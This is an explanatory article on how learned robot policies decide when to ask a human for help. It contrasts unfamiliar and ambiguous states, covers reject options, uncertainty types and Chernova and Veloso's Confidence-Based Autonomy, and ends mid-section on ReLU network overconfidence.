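# Unfamiliar and ambiguous states: when a learned policy should ask a person for help

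## Two reasons a learned policy may not know what to do

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A state is the description of the current situation that the policy receives as input, such as sensor readings or an image. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for many tasks it is easier to have a program learn one from demonstrations, which are training examples that pair a state with the action a teacher took in it. For example, a person might steer a robot around a chair twenty times while the robot records its sensor readings and the steering. A learning program then looks for a rule that reproduces what the person did.

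No teacher can demonstrate every state, so the rule has to generalise, which means giving sensible actions in states that differ somewhat from the examples. It often does, but where it may not, the robot can make a help request, pausing to ask a person for an action, an answer or a takeover. Help requests take up the person's time, so a robot that makes one every few seconds is of little use, but if it never asks, it will at some point act in a state where the rule no longer holds. The designer therefore needs a test for when the robot should ask.

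Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, argued that one test is not enough, because a robot can need help for two different reasons. An *unfamiliar state* is far from every training example. An *ambiguous state* is near training examples whose action labels conflict: the teacher acted differently in situations that looked similar. They list inconsistent demonstrations, sensor noise, and a mismatch between what the teacher and the robot can perceive as causes of such conflicts.

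Nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from the current state to the most similar training example, shows how unfamiliar a state is. Classifier confidence shows whether a state is ambiguous. When a robot has only a short list of possible actions, its policy is in effect a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, with one class per action. Its confidence is the score, often a probability, that it gives to its top-ranked action. The designer also needs a threshold for each measure, the value at which the policy switches between acting and asking. Chernova and Veloso's algorithm, which they tried on a simulated car, lets the robot act only if the distance is small enough and the confidence high enough.

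### Three boxes

Suppose a two-armed warehouse robot has to learn whether to lift a box with one hand or two. Its state is a single number, the weight of the box. A teacher lifts boxes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kg with one hand and boxes of 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 kg with two. These demonstrations would split cleanly by weight, except that the teacher used two hands for the 9 kg box and one hand for the heavier 10 kg box.

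A standard way to turn such data into a policy is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the examples. The curve gives the probability that two hands is the right label for a box of weight *w*:

$$P(\text{two hands}\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.12\,(w-9.5)}}$$

The fitted curve crosses one half at 9.5 kg because the two sets of weights mirror each other around that point. Its slope of 1.12 comes from the overlap between the sets. If the teacher had used one hand for the 9 kg box and two for the 10 kg box, a steeper curve would always have fitted better, and the best fit would have been a vertical step.

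Now three new boxes arrive. The first weighs 5 kg. Its nearest neighbours are the 4 kg and 6 kg boxes, each at a distance of 1. The curve gives a confidence of 0.99 for one hand, so the robot should lift the box without asking for help.

A 9.6 kg box puts the policy in an ambiguous state. It is even closer to the training data, only 0.4 kg from the 10 kg box, but confidence drops to 0.53, barely above chance. The classifier predicts two hands, while the nearest demonstration used one.

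The last box weighs 40 kg. The nearest example, at 17 kg, is 23 kg away, in a data set where no example is more than 2 kg from its neighbour. Yet the policy's confidence in using two hands is within two parts in a thousand trillion of 1, and the robot lifts the box with both hands. Confidence depends only on how far the weight is from the 9.5 kg boundary, so it keeps rising as the box gets heavier, even beyond the heaviest demonstration. A common family of neural networks provably behaves in much the same way.

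Chernova and Veloso call this kind of mistake over-generalisation, which means applying a learned rule to states too different from the examples for the rule to hold. The right response to a 40 kg box is to fetch a hoist, but nobody demonstrated that action, so the policy never learned it. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 between using one hand and using two. Two hands is the better of those options, but the confidence score compares only the learned actions, so it can't show that the right one is missing.

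None of these three boxes is both far from the training examples and low in confidence. No box can be both when weight is the only input, but a second input makes it possible. Suppose the robot also measures width, and every training box was about 40 cm wide. Width then played no part in the teacher's choices, and the classifier may well have learned to ignore it. If it did, a 9.5 kg box two metres wide would get a confidence of one half and also be far from every training example.

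| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the examples** | Familiar and clear (5 kg). Act. | Ambiguous (9.6 kg). Ask which of the known actions fits, unless either would do. |
| **Far from the examples** | Unfamiliar, with a danger of over-generalisation (40 kg). Ask, and ignore the confidence. | Unfamiliar (9.5 kg and two metres wide). Ask, and allow for an answer outside the known actions. |

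Asking for help doesn't resolve the ambiguity when either action would do. Chernova and Veloso describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides. Left and right are equally good, so human teachers pick one arbitrarily each time, and their demonstrations conflict however many they give. A robot that asks whenever its confidence is low will keep asking at that spot, because no answer can settle the conflict. It should instead recognise that both directions are acceptable and pick one.

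Even in the top left cell, the policy may choose the wrong action. A 5 kg box with a rotten bottom gives the same reading as a sound one, because neither measure reflects a difference that the state leaves out. Distance also depends on the designer's choices. If the state includes both weight and width, the designer has to decide how many centimetres count as much as a kilogram, and a poor choice can make an unfamiliar box look familiar.

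### The reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline to classify an input is much older than learning robots. C. K. Chow laid its foundations in two pattern-recognition papers, from 1957 and 1970, and it is now called classification with a *reject option*. Rejected inputs can go to a person. In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) mention driver-assistance systems that switch off when uncertainty is high and hand responsibility back to the driver.

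Chow's rule comes from comparing the penalties for answering and rejecting. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *a*. If the most likely class has probability *p*, answering has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, while rejecting always has a penalty of *a*. Rejecting is therefore better when *p* is below 1 − *a*. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, state the rule in the same form, rejecting when the highest class probability is below a threshold.

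Suppose that for the warehouse robot, asking the staff a question is a tenth as bad as a wrong grip. The robot should then ask whenever its confidence is below 0.9, which on the fitted curve means any box between about 7.5 and 11.5 kg. If asking is at least half as bad as a wrong grip, the robot should never ask, because the better of two actions always has a probability of at least one half.

Chow's rule catches the 9.6 kg box but misses the 40 kg one. The rule is optimal on the assumption that the designer knows the true probabilities, a condition that Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) spell out in their survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*. The curve is at least estimated from neighbouring data near 9.6 kg, but it is pure extrapolation at 40 kg. Fischer and colleagues add that the costs have to be known and constant. They are not constant here, because the wrong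 grip on a 9.6 kg box wastes a few seconds, while a two-handed attempt at 40 kg could wreck an arm.

Fischer and colleagues sketch a simple scheme that checks the labels of the three nearest training examples and treats the classification as more certain if all three agree. At 5 kg, all three labels are "one hand". At 9.6 kg, the nearest examples are the 10, 9 and 11 kg boxes, and their labels differ. At 40 kg, the nearest are the 17, 15 and 13 kg boxes, all lifted with two hands, so the scheme treats the classification as more certain even though 40 kg is far from all of them. The scheme tests only for ambiguity, because it uses distance to choose the neighbours and then counts their labels. To detect an unfamiliar state, the designer has to keep the distance itself.

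Pattern recognition researchers added that second test later. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace it to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson, whose "distance reject" excludes inputs too far from all the known classes. The two tests are now called *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*. Many novelty rejectors estimate how densely the training data fill each region and reject inputs from the empty ones. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical model whose rejector withholds predictions for patients younger than any in the training data.

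Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues sort the causes of doubt under the same two headings. Overlapping classes and labelling errors lead to ambiguity rejection, while inherently rare inputs and a shift in the kind of input between training and use lead to novelty rejection. They show how a single procedure, conformal prediction, can yield both kinds of rejection. The procedure tries each possible label on the new input and measures how unusual the input with that label would be compared with the training examples. It keeps a label only if enough of the examples are at least as unusual. When there are two possible labels and the procedure keeps one, the classifier answers with that label. If it keeps both, the classifier rejects the input as ambiguous, and if it keeps neither, the classifier rejects the input as novel.

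In the ten-box example, a box's strangeness can be measured as the difference in weight between it and the nearest other box with the same label. A label is dropped if no more than a tenth of the boxes, counting the new one, are at least as strange as the new box would be with that label. For the 5 kg box, "one hand" is kept. "Two hands" is dropped because the nearest two-handed box is 4 kg away, and every other box is closer than that to one with its own label. At 9.6 kg, both labels are kept because each has a box close in weight. At 40 kg, the nearest one-handed box is 30 kg away and the nearest two-handed box is 23 kg away, so both labels are dropped and the set is empty.

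But the result depends heavily on how strangeness is defined. If it is one minus the fitted curve's probability for the label, "two hands" at 40 kg becomes the least strange label in the data set. It is then the only label left, so the robot lifts. Fischer and colleagues warn that this choice of definition is critical in practice and that a poor one makes the results meaningless. A procedure that can identify a state as novel still needs a distance, or a similar measure, to do so.

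### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers draw what looks like the same distinction between *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. On the usual definition, more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

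The two pairs of terms roughly match. Ruggieri and Pugnana assign ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection to epistemic uncertainty. The box example suggests why. A few demonstrations with boxes of 30 to 50 kg would remove the doubt about the 40 kg box, but a thousand more around 9.5 kg might only confirm that the teacher uses each grip about half the time.

With only ten examples, the overlap at 9 and 10 kg could be a real feature of the task or one slip by the teacher. A thousand demonstrations would show which, so part of the doubt in an ambiguous state can be epistemic. Chernova and Veloso allowed for this, writing that additional demonstrations may help to disambiguate such states.

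The match is even weaker when the robot lacks a sensor. Suppose the teacher was consistent all along, because the 10 kg box had a handle and the 9 kg box did not. The robot only weighs boxes, so the teacher's choices look contradictory in its data. More demonstrations of the same kind will never remove the conflict, which makes it aleatoric by the usual definition, but a camera that detects handles would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general case with two classes that overlap along one measured feature and separate cleanly when a second is added. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to a setting, which includes the choice of inputs. They also point out that more features make a model harder to fit, so the extra input lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. The robot with the new camera has fewer ambiguous states and more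 unfamiliar ones, at least until someone demonstrates heavy boxes with handles and light boxes without.

Engineers who study structural risk had reached a similar view. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory otherwise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so even the coin's uncertainty could be reclassified as epistemic.

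Some critics think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have become a hindrance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found researchers using "epistemic" for several different quantities, some based on the density of the data, some on information and some on variance. They argue that two words cannot cover all these concepts, and would instead measure uncertainty by the loss expected from the best available action. If every wrong grip counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − *p*, the same number that Chow's rule compares with the loss assigned to asking a question. The approach is coherent, but it would not make the robot ask for help at 40 kg, where the expected loss is practically zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues say explicitly that an action can be optimal under a set of beliefs that fit reality badly. A separate check on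 whether the beliefs rest on any nearby data is still necessary.

A critique from 2026 bears more directly on unfamiliar states. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual way of measuring it. The measure splits the total uncertainty about a label *Y* into two terms, given some hidden fact *J* about the world:

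$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(Y\mid J)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(J;Y)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *H* stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The aleatoric term is the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew *J*, and the epistemic term is what knowing *J* would remove. (All three terms are averages, taken after the learner has seen its training data.)

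In Young's counterexample, *J* is the result of a fair coin flip, and inputs come from two regions. In region 1 the label equals *J*. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to *J*. The total uncertainty about the label of an input in region 1 is one bit. Anyone who knew *J* would know that label, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic by the measure. Yet the uncertainty is irreducible by the definition, because the training data carry no information about *J*, however many examples there are, though a single example from region 1 would remove all of it.

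Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Suppose a supervisor sees that the robot is unsure about heavy boxes, such as the 40 kg one, and orders another thousand demonstrations with the usual 2 to 17 kg boxes. The robot may learn nothing about hoists from them. The result still holds if a small share of the ordinary data comes from the rare region. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to one over that share. If one box in ten thousand is heavy, the training set needs something like ten thousand boxes before it is much use for learning to handle heavy ones.

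Young considers the obvious objection that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data or other. Young answers that people often do take it literally in practice, for instance when a system responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. That seems right about data collection, but it applies less to help requests. A robot that stops in front of a 40 kg box and asks for help is collecting an example from the region where it has none, and one answer there can be more useful than any number of routine demonstrations.

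In an ambiguous state, asking for help can solve the current case without teaching the policy anything. If the cause is a missing sensor, the person's answer adds one more label to a set that already conflicts, and the policy may be no better afterwards. The person can still get the current box right by looking at the handle. Ruggieri and Pugnana make this point about systems that defer to human experts, who can use knowledge and features the model does not have, such as an additional medical test. Requests caused by a missing sensor will therefore not die away as training goes on.

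The missing hoist doesn't fit comfortably under either of the two old terms. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts such cases in a third category, *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's variables and categories are adequate. In that scheme, epistemic uncertainty concerns quantities defined within those variables and categories. If a robot knew only two grips and its interface let the teacher reply only "one hand" or "two hands", it could collect labels for 40 kg boxes indefinitely and every one would be wrong.

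## Confidence-Based Autonomy: a simulated driver that asks its teacher

Programs have asked for help while learning since at least the 1990s. The learner in Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996) asked for advice whenever it rated its available actions about equally. In Dogged Learning, which Daniel Grollman and Odest Chadwicke Jenkins introduced in 2007, a robot shows its teacher how certain it is, and the teacher uses that to decide what to demonstrate next. As Grollman (2010) describes in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, the person and the learned policy each propose an action with a confidence attached, and whichever has the higher confidence controls the robot. If neither confidence reaches a preset minimum, a default controller takes over.

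Chernova and Veloso's algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, adds nearest-neighbour distance as a second test alongside confidence. It calculates the thresholds for both from the demonstrations, whereas earlier designers had picked a confidence threshold by hand. The algorithm has two parts. In Confident Execution, the robot chooses between acting and asking the teacher. Corrective Demonstration lets the teacher correct the robot when it has acted alone and made a mistake.

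### From sensing to asking

Confident Execution runs through the same steps each time the robot finishes an action:

1. The robot reads its sensors to get the current state.
2. It calculates the distance to the nearest demonstration and runs the classifier, which returns an action and a confidence.
3. If the distance is below its threshold and the confidence is above its own, the robot carries out the action.
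4. Otherwise the robot pauses and makes a help request.
5. When the teacher chooses an action, the robot adds the state and that action to its demonstrations, retrains the classifier and recalculates both thresholds. Then it carries out the teacher's action.

The robot starts with no demonstrations, so the distance threshold is zero and the confidence threshold is infinite. No state can pass, so the robot asks about every state until it has enough data to fit a classifier. As demonstrations accumulate, more states pass both tests and the robot asks less often. Learning ends when the robot can do the task repeatedly without asking.

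While the robot waits for the teacher's answer, it keeps reading its sensors. If the scene changes into one that passes both tests, it carries on by itself. If the teacher answers first, the robot pairs the answer with its latest state, since the teacher was most likely looking at that one.

*Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) describes how real robots asked their teacher for help. Sony's humanoid robot QRIO said "What should I do now?" and opened its arms, while the four-legged AIBO lit the lamps on its head and back. The teacher then picked an action from a list on a screen, which also showed the policy's preferred action as a recommendation. That recommendation is a reasonable hint in an ambiguous state, but it could mislead the teacher in an unfamiliar one, such as the warehouse robot's 40 kg box, for which the screen would recommend two hands.

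A robot should ask for help during a task, even if the teacher could record demonstrations beforehand, because some unfamiliar states result from the robot's own errors and it has to practise to find them. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that small errors cascade. Any learned policy makes an occasional mistake, and an early one can carry the robot into a state the teacher never visited, where the policy is more likely to go wrong again. For instance, a good driver's demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from drifting half out of a lane.

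Osa and colleagues' survey discusses Confidence-Based Autonomy alongside DAgger, a method for the same problem that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011. Both methods gather states by letting the learned policy do some of the driving. DAgger has the expert label every state visited, while Confidence-Based Autonomy collects labels only for states that fail a test and for mistakes the teacher notices.

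Corrective Demonstration deals with those mistakes. Whenever the robot acts alone, the program stores the state that led to the action. If the teacher enters a different action while the robot is still moving, the program pairs the teacher's choice with the stored state, adds the pair to the demonstrations and retrains. In Chernova and Veloso's example, a car gets too close to the one ahead. The teacher presses the key for changing lanes, and the program pairs that action with the state that led the car to go straight on, rather than the later state in which the teacher reacted.

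In the version Chernova tested, the robot finishes a wrong action even if the teacher corrects it, because stopping halfway through a movement can leave the robot unstable. The correction therefore improves only later attempts. If the teacher presses the wrong key, an undo button on the robots' control screen can erase the last demonstration, but it doesn't reverse anything the robot did as a result.

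### The distance threshold

Chernova and Veloso measure distance in a straight line, treating the numbers in the state as coordinates. To set the threshold, they take the distance from each demonstration to its own nearest neighbour, average these distances and multiply by three:

$$\tau_{\text{dist}}=3\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d_j$$

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the distance from demonstration *j* to the nearest other one. The rule needs no knowledge of the task, because the spacing of the data sets the scale. The paper does not derive the factor of three.

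Of the ten training boxes from the warehouse, six have a nearest neighbour 2 kg away, and the other four, which weigh 8 to 11 kg, have one 1 kg away. The average distance is 1.6 kg and the threshold is 4.8 kg. The 40 kg box is 23 kg from the nearest example, so the robot asks, as it does for any box of 21.8 kg or more. The rule lets it generalise up to that limit, so it lifts a 20 kg box without asking, although the heaviest box it has been shown weighs 17 kg.

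The 40 kg box gets high confidence because it lies beyond all the examples. Chernova and Veloso describe a data set shaped like a doughnut, where the unfamiliar state lies in the middle of the examples. They point out that many classifiers would assign their highest confidence to the empty centre.

This can happen with a robot lawnmower, for example. Suppose someone leads it round a circular pond and it records 36 evenly spaced positions, each 5 metres from the centre, all with the action "mow". One common kind of classifier models the examples of an action as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is densest at the average of the points. The average of these 36 positions is the middle of the pond, so the fitted density there is *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as high as at the recorded positions. If confidence rises with density, the classifier's confidence in "mow" is highest in the middle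 of the pond.

The distance test correctly classes the middle of the pond as unfamiliar. Neighbouring positions are 0.87 metres apart, which makes the threshold 2.6 metres, and the middle is 5 metres from any of them. But the test works here only because the demonstrations are close together. With 12 positions round the same pond, the spacing would be 2.6 metres and the threshold 7.8 metres, so the middle would count as familiar. Chernova and Veloso are right that distance is a reliable guide to similarity even for a ring, but the threshold is less reliable because it depends on how densely the teacher sampled.

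The threshold also changes as the robot learns, and a single isolated example can loosen it for every state, which a designer might not want. Suppose the robot asks about a 30 kg box and the teacher answers "two hands". That box is 13 kg heavier than its nearest neighbour, so it raises the average distance to 2.6 kg and the threshold to 7.9 kg. Under the old threshold, the robot would still have asked about boxes between 21.8 and 25.2 kg, since they are far from both 17 kg and 30 kg. Under the new one, it lifts everything up to 37.9 kg without asking.

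Crowded examples lower the threshold instead. If the robot asks about nine boxes weighing 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 9.9 kg, the average distance falls by half and the threshold drops to 2.4 kg. The robot now asks about the 20 kg box that it would have lifted before, although the only change is the extra questions about a different, ambiguous weight. A continuous recording can have the same effect, because examples taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical.

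### One confidence threshold for each boundary

Earlier systems compared confidence with one fixed number, and Chernova cites 0.5 and 0.25 as examples. A fixed threshold can work in a simple task. Chernova taught an AIBO robot to walk round a maze using three distance readings (left, right and ahead) and four actions, with the threshold set at two standard deviations from the centre of the most likely Gaussian. The robot needed 53 demonstrations over five trips round the maze, and then completed ten more trips correctly on its own.

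With harder data, a single threshold can fail in three ways, which Chernova and Veloso illustrate with small made-up data sets. It can be too strict. In their example, two actions separate perfectly, but the threshold marks 28% of the points as uncertain, so the robot would ask about them unnecessarily. The same threshold can be too lax where the actions overlap, so the robot acts when it should ask. It can also suit one action but not another. In their example, the data points for one action lie close together and those for the other are widely scattered, and a threshold that is right for the compact group marks 42% of the scattered group as uncertain. A task with many actions has many boundaries between them, and there may be no single threshold that suits them all.

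Their remedy is to give each decision boundary its own threshold. They set aside part of the demonstrations, train the classifier on the rest and run it on the part they kept back, for which they already know the teacher's actions. For each boundary they collect the points that the classifier got wrong and average its confidence in those wrong answers:

$$\tau_{\text{conf},i}=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{m\in M_i}c_m$$

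*M<sub>i</sub>* is the set of points that boundary *i* put in the wrong class, and *c<sub>m</sub>* is the classifier's confidence in its answer for point *m*. The reasoning is that a classifier that has been wrong at one level of confidence will probably be wrong again at that level or below.

The curve fitted to the boxes wrongly assigns the 9 kg box to one hand and the 10 kg box to two, each with a confidence of about 0.64. These errors set the threshold for each grip at 0.64, so the robot asks about boxes from 9 to 10 kg, including the 9.6 kg box. The 5 kg box correctly passes both tests.

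Chow's rule, which weighs how bad a question is against how bad an error is, would give the same threshold if a question were 0.36 times as bad as a wrong grip. Chernova and Veloso include neither in their formula, so the robot would ask about the same range of weights whether a wrong grip scuffed the cardboard or broke an arm. They do say that a designer who wants more caution can use the maximum confidence among the errors instead of the average.

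Because the threshold is an average, some of the known errors lie above it. If the classifier made three errors with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95, the threshold would be 0.70, and the driver would not ask its teacher before repeating the 0.95 error. They chose the average so that a few noisy points would not push the threshold up, accepting that some confident errors would get through.

This calculation uses the training boxes because ten examples are too few to set any aside. Without the 9 kg box, the other nine separate cleanly by weight. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, which assigns the missing box to one hand with a confidence of 1. Leaving out the 10 kg box causes the same problem in reverse. Holding out each box in turn would therefore put both thresholds at 1, which no confidence can exceed, so the robot would ask about every box.

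When the classifier makes no errors on the held-out points, the confidence threshold is zero, and Chernova and Veloso say the model can then generalise freely. If confidence is a probability, every state then passes the confidence test. This is harmless in well-sampled regions, but beyond the data the distance test is the only safeguard left.

On the three made-up data sets, the separate thresholds removed the needless uncertainty in the two that separate cleanly and put the overlapping region of the third below the threshold. Chernova and Veloso also tried the rule with four classifiers on another sample data set. The classifiers got 98.5% to 99.1% of the points right, misclassified at most 0.4% and left 0.8% to 1.4% for the teacher. The thresholds ranged from about −69 to 335 because each type of classifier scores confidence on its own scale.

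With Gaussian models, unlike with the warehouse robot's curve, confidence falls in every direction away from the centre of a cluster, so it is low across large areas far from the overlap. Chernova and Veloso consider this a drawback because it leads to more questions than ambiguity alone would justify. But it helps to detect unfamiliar states, at least wherever the threshold is above zero.

### Learning to drive

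They tested the method on a simulated motorway with three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side. The learner's car travels at a constant 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph. It can't brake, so it has to change lanes to avoid them. Its three actions are to stay in lane, move one lane left and move one lane right.

The state consists of the car's current lane and the distances to the nearest car in the left, centre and right traffic lanes, with distances measured on a scale from −25 to 25. With distances rounded to whole numbers, there are more than 600,000 possible states. Chernova and Veloso added random noise to the distances to make the task harder.

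Besides the noise, missing information probably made some states ambiguous. The state includes only the nearest car in each lane, which may be behind the learner, so a car 3 units behind can hide another 5 units ahead. The state also leaves out the other cars' speeds, although the gap to a car doing 20 mph closes twice as fast as the gap to one doing 40. A teacher who watches the whole road can respond to both differences and so give different answers in states that look identical to the policy. Some of the conflicts would then remain however many demonstrations the teacher gave.

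One of the two authors gave all the demonstrations, using a keyboard. Training began with about a minute of ordinary driving, which supplied 300 examples. Without them, the program would have started with no data and kept asking the teacher for help. The program then retrained the policy after every ten new demonstrations. Each action had its own set of Gaussians, and the total number of Gaussians varied between 9 and 41 during one training run. There were too many, and the number changed too much, for anyone to set the thresholds by hand.

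After every 100 demonstrations, Chernova and Veloso tested the policy for 1,000 timesteps, a little over three minutes, on a stretch of road not used in training. To see whether the car drove like the teacher, they measured how it divided its time between lanes. They also measured its collision rate, the share of timesteps it spent in contact with another car. A car that drove straight down the middle lane and hit every car in it would have a collision rate of 30%, and the teacher's rate was zero.

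They compared five ways of choosing the demonstrations:

| Method | Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations, including the first 300 | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | The teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Confident Execution, single threshold | The car, by asking | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Confident Execution, multiple thresholds | The car, by asking | 504 | 1.9% |
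| Corrective Demonstration only | The teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Full Confidence-Based Autonomy | Both | 703 | 0% |

The teacher-guided runs show how hard it is to guess what a policy still needs to learn. After 500 demonstrations, the car kept to the empty left shoulder, where it had few collisions but did not drive like its teacher. After 600, it had moved to the centre lane but had not learned to avoid other cars, and its collision rate was 38.8%, higher than that of a car that never steered. The policy became stable only after about 1,100 demonstrations.

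Letting the car ask its teacher, with a separate threshold for each boundary, cut the total to 504. The comparison with a single threshold is fairly strong because the researchers tried several values by hand and reported the best. The single-threshold car still made twice as many demands on the teacher and ended with a higher collision rate.

The totals are not strictly comparable, though, because teacher-guided training stopped when the teacher saw no more improvement, while Confident Execution stopped when the car no longer asked for help. The car with the single threshold was already driving much like the teacher after 700 demonstrations, but it went on to request another 300. The final collision rates also differ little. On a test of 1,000 timesteps, 1.9% and 2.7% are 19 and 27 timesteps, a gap of less than two seconds of driving. With one teacher and one test road, that is too little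 to rank the methods that left some collisions. The drop to zero is more persuasive, since both methods with corrections achieved it and none of the others did.

Corrections alone produced a policy with no collisions, using 156 fewer demonstrations than the full method, in which the car also asks for help. But the car collided 278 times during training with corrections alone, compared with 188 times with the full method. Those 90 extra collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they would rule out training a real robot this way. Corrections also require a teacher who watches all the time, and Chernova and Veloso had to slow the simulation from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could respond accurately.

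Chernova and Veloso report that 83% of the full method's demonstrations came through Confident Execution, and that 73 of the last 100 were corrections. The 83% must include the 300 opening examples, which the car did not request. Otherwise the whole run would have had only about 69 corrections, fewer than the 73 in its last 100 demonstrations. Excluding those opening examples, the car made roughly 280 help requests and the teacher made about 120 corrections, compared with 247 when training used corrections alone. Asking for help therefore roughly halved the teacher's corrections, but some requests were unnecessary because the car would have acted correctly anyway.

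If the thresholds are so loose that every state passes, the full method becomes corrections only. A designer can tighten the thresholds to get fewer collisions, but the driver will ask more questions.

### Confident mistakes and an untested distance

In both versions of Confident Execution, the car was still hitting other cars when it stopped asking for help. Typically it moved into a lane too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. Neither test is suited to detecting this. A merge that is slightly too tight looks almost the same as a safe one, so there is a demonstration nearby, and if the boundary between "stay" and "move left" is slightly misplaced, the classifier can be confident on the wrong side of it. Grollman notes that a robot can do the wrong thing confidently and the right thing with low confidence, and so treats confidence and errors as separate kinds of information.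 In the driving study, information about errors came only from the teacher's corrections.

None of the five methods uses the confidence test or the distance test alone, so the experiment cannot show how many of the help requests came from unfamiliar states or whether those requests prevented any collisions. The fall from 1,008 demonstrations to 504 reflects a better way of setting the confidence threshold, so the case for the distance test rests on the argument about the ring. The Gaussian models make the distance test's contribution even harder to judge. Their confidence falls away from the data, so the confidence test may have caught some of the unfamiliar states that the distance test was meant to catch.

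The task also gave the distance test few unfamiliar states to detect late in training. The test road had its own traffic pattern, but the lanes and range of speeds were the same as in training. It had no unusual hazards, such as a lorry with an overhanging load or a car coming the wrong way. It is unclear whether distance would have picked out the differences that matter. Straight-line distance counts a change of one lane the same as a change of one unit in the gap to another car, so unless someone rescales the values, a state on the shoulder can be close to a demonstration from the middle of the road.

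In 2016, Amir, Kamar and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, using the video game Pac-Man. Their learner improved by trial and error and could ask a better-trained program for a limited amount of advice. One version used Clouse's rule, asking when the estimated values of its moves were close together. Another used a rule modelled on Chernova and Veloso's distance test, asking when the nearest state it had visited was further away than average. The learner did better with either rule than with no advice, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two rules.

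In a second set of trials, the learner's request only drew the teacher's attention, and the teacher then gave advice if a wrong move would do serious harm. Both rules for asking worked worse than asking at random, because when the learner was unsure or in an unfamiliar state, a mistake would seldom have gotten Pac-Man eaten. A small difference between the moves can mean that none of them does much harm. Amir and colleagues add that finding the truly unfamiliar states probably requires a measure of similarity designed for the task.

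The distance rule did relatively better when the learner had trained in a version of the game without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. States near a pellet were then both unfamiliar and important. The learner that asked by Clouse's rule still scored higher after 400 games, but the one that asked by distance used significantly less of the teacher's attention. This is some evidence that distance becomes more useful when the training data lack something important. The evidence is indirect because the learner and the teacher were both programs, the distance threshold was a third of Chernova and Veloso's, and no version of the learner combined the two tests.

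Confidence-Based Autonomy also depends on two assumptions that the driving study did not test. The first is that the robot can safely pause. The simulator froze the traffic during every help request, which is impossible on a real motorway. Grollman notes that a person who suddenly has to take control may have been attending to something else, and that the situation may have changed by the time they understand it. The second assumption is that the teacher is right. The program stores each answer as the correct action for that state, so a teacher's consistent bad habit becomes part of the policy, and measures of distance or confidence will not reveal it.

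Where pausing is safe, a robot that stops when it is unsure can also wait for a busy teacher. Chernova used this to let one person train up to seven AIBOs at once.

Chernova and Veloso suggest, as an idea for further study, leaving Confident Execution on after training so that a working robot can report faults and unexpected inputs. The distance test would probably matter most here, since a robot in long use will meet things that nobody thought to demonstrate. Osa and colleagues leave this test out of their summary of the algorithm. In their version, the robot asks when its confidence is below a threshold or when the teacher sees a mistake, so a warehouse robot built from it would try to lift the 40 kg box.

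## Neural networks that are certain far from their training data

The simulated car's state consisted of four numbers, and its Gaussian models grew less confident farther from their clusters of examples. Policies that work from camera images usually rely on neural networks, and the most common kind, ReLU networks, can grow more confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input far enough drives such a network's confidence in one class towards 1.

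### From scores to certainty

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to every result. In a ReLU network, that function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The last layer gives each class *k* a score, *f<sub>k</sub>*, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

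$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r}e^{f_r(x)}}$$

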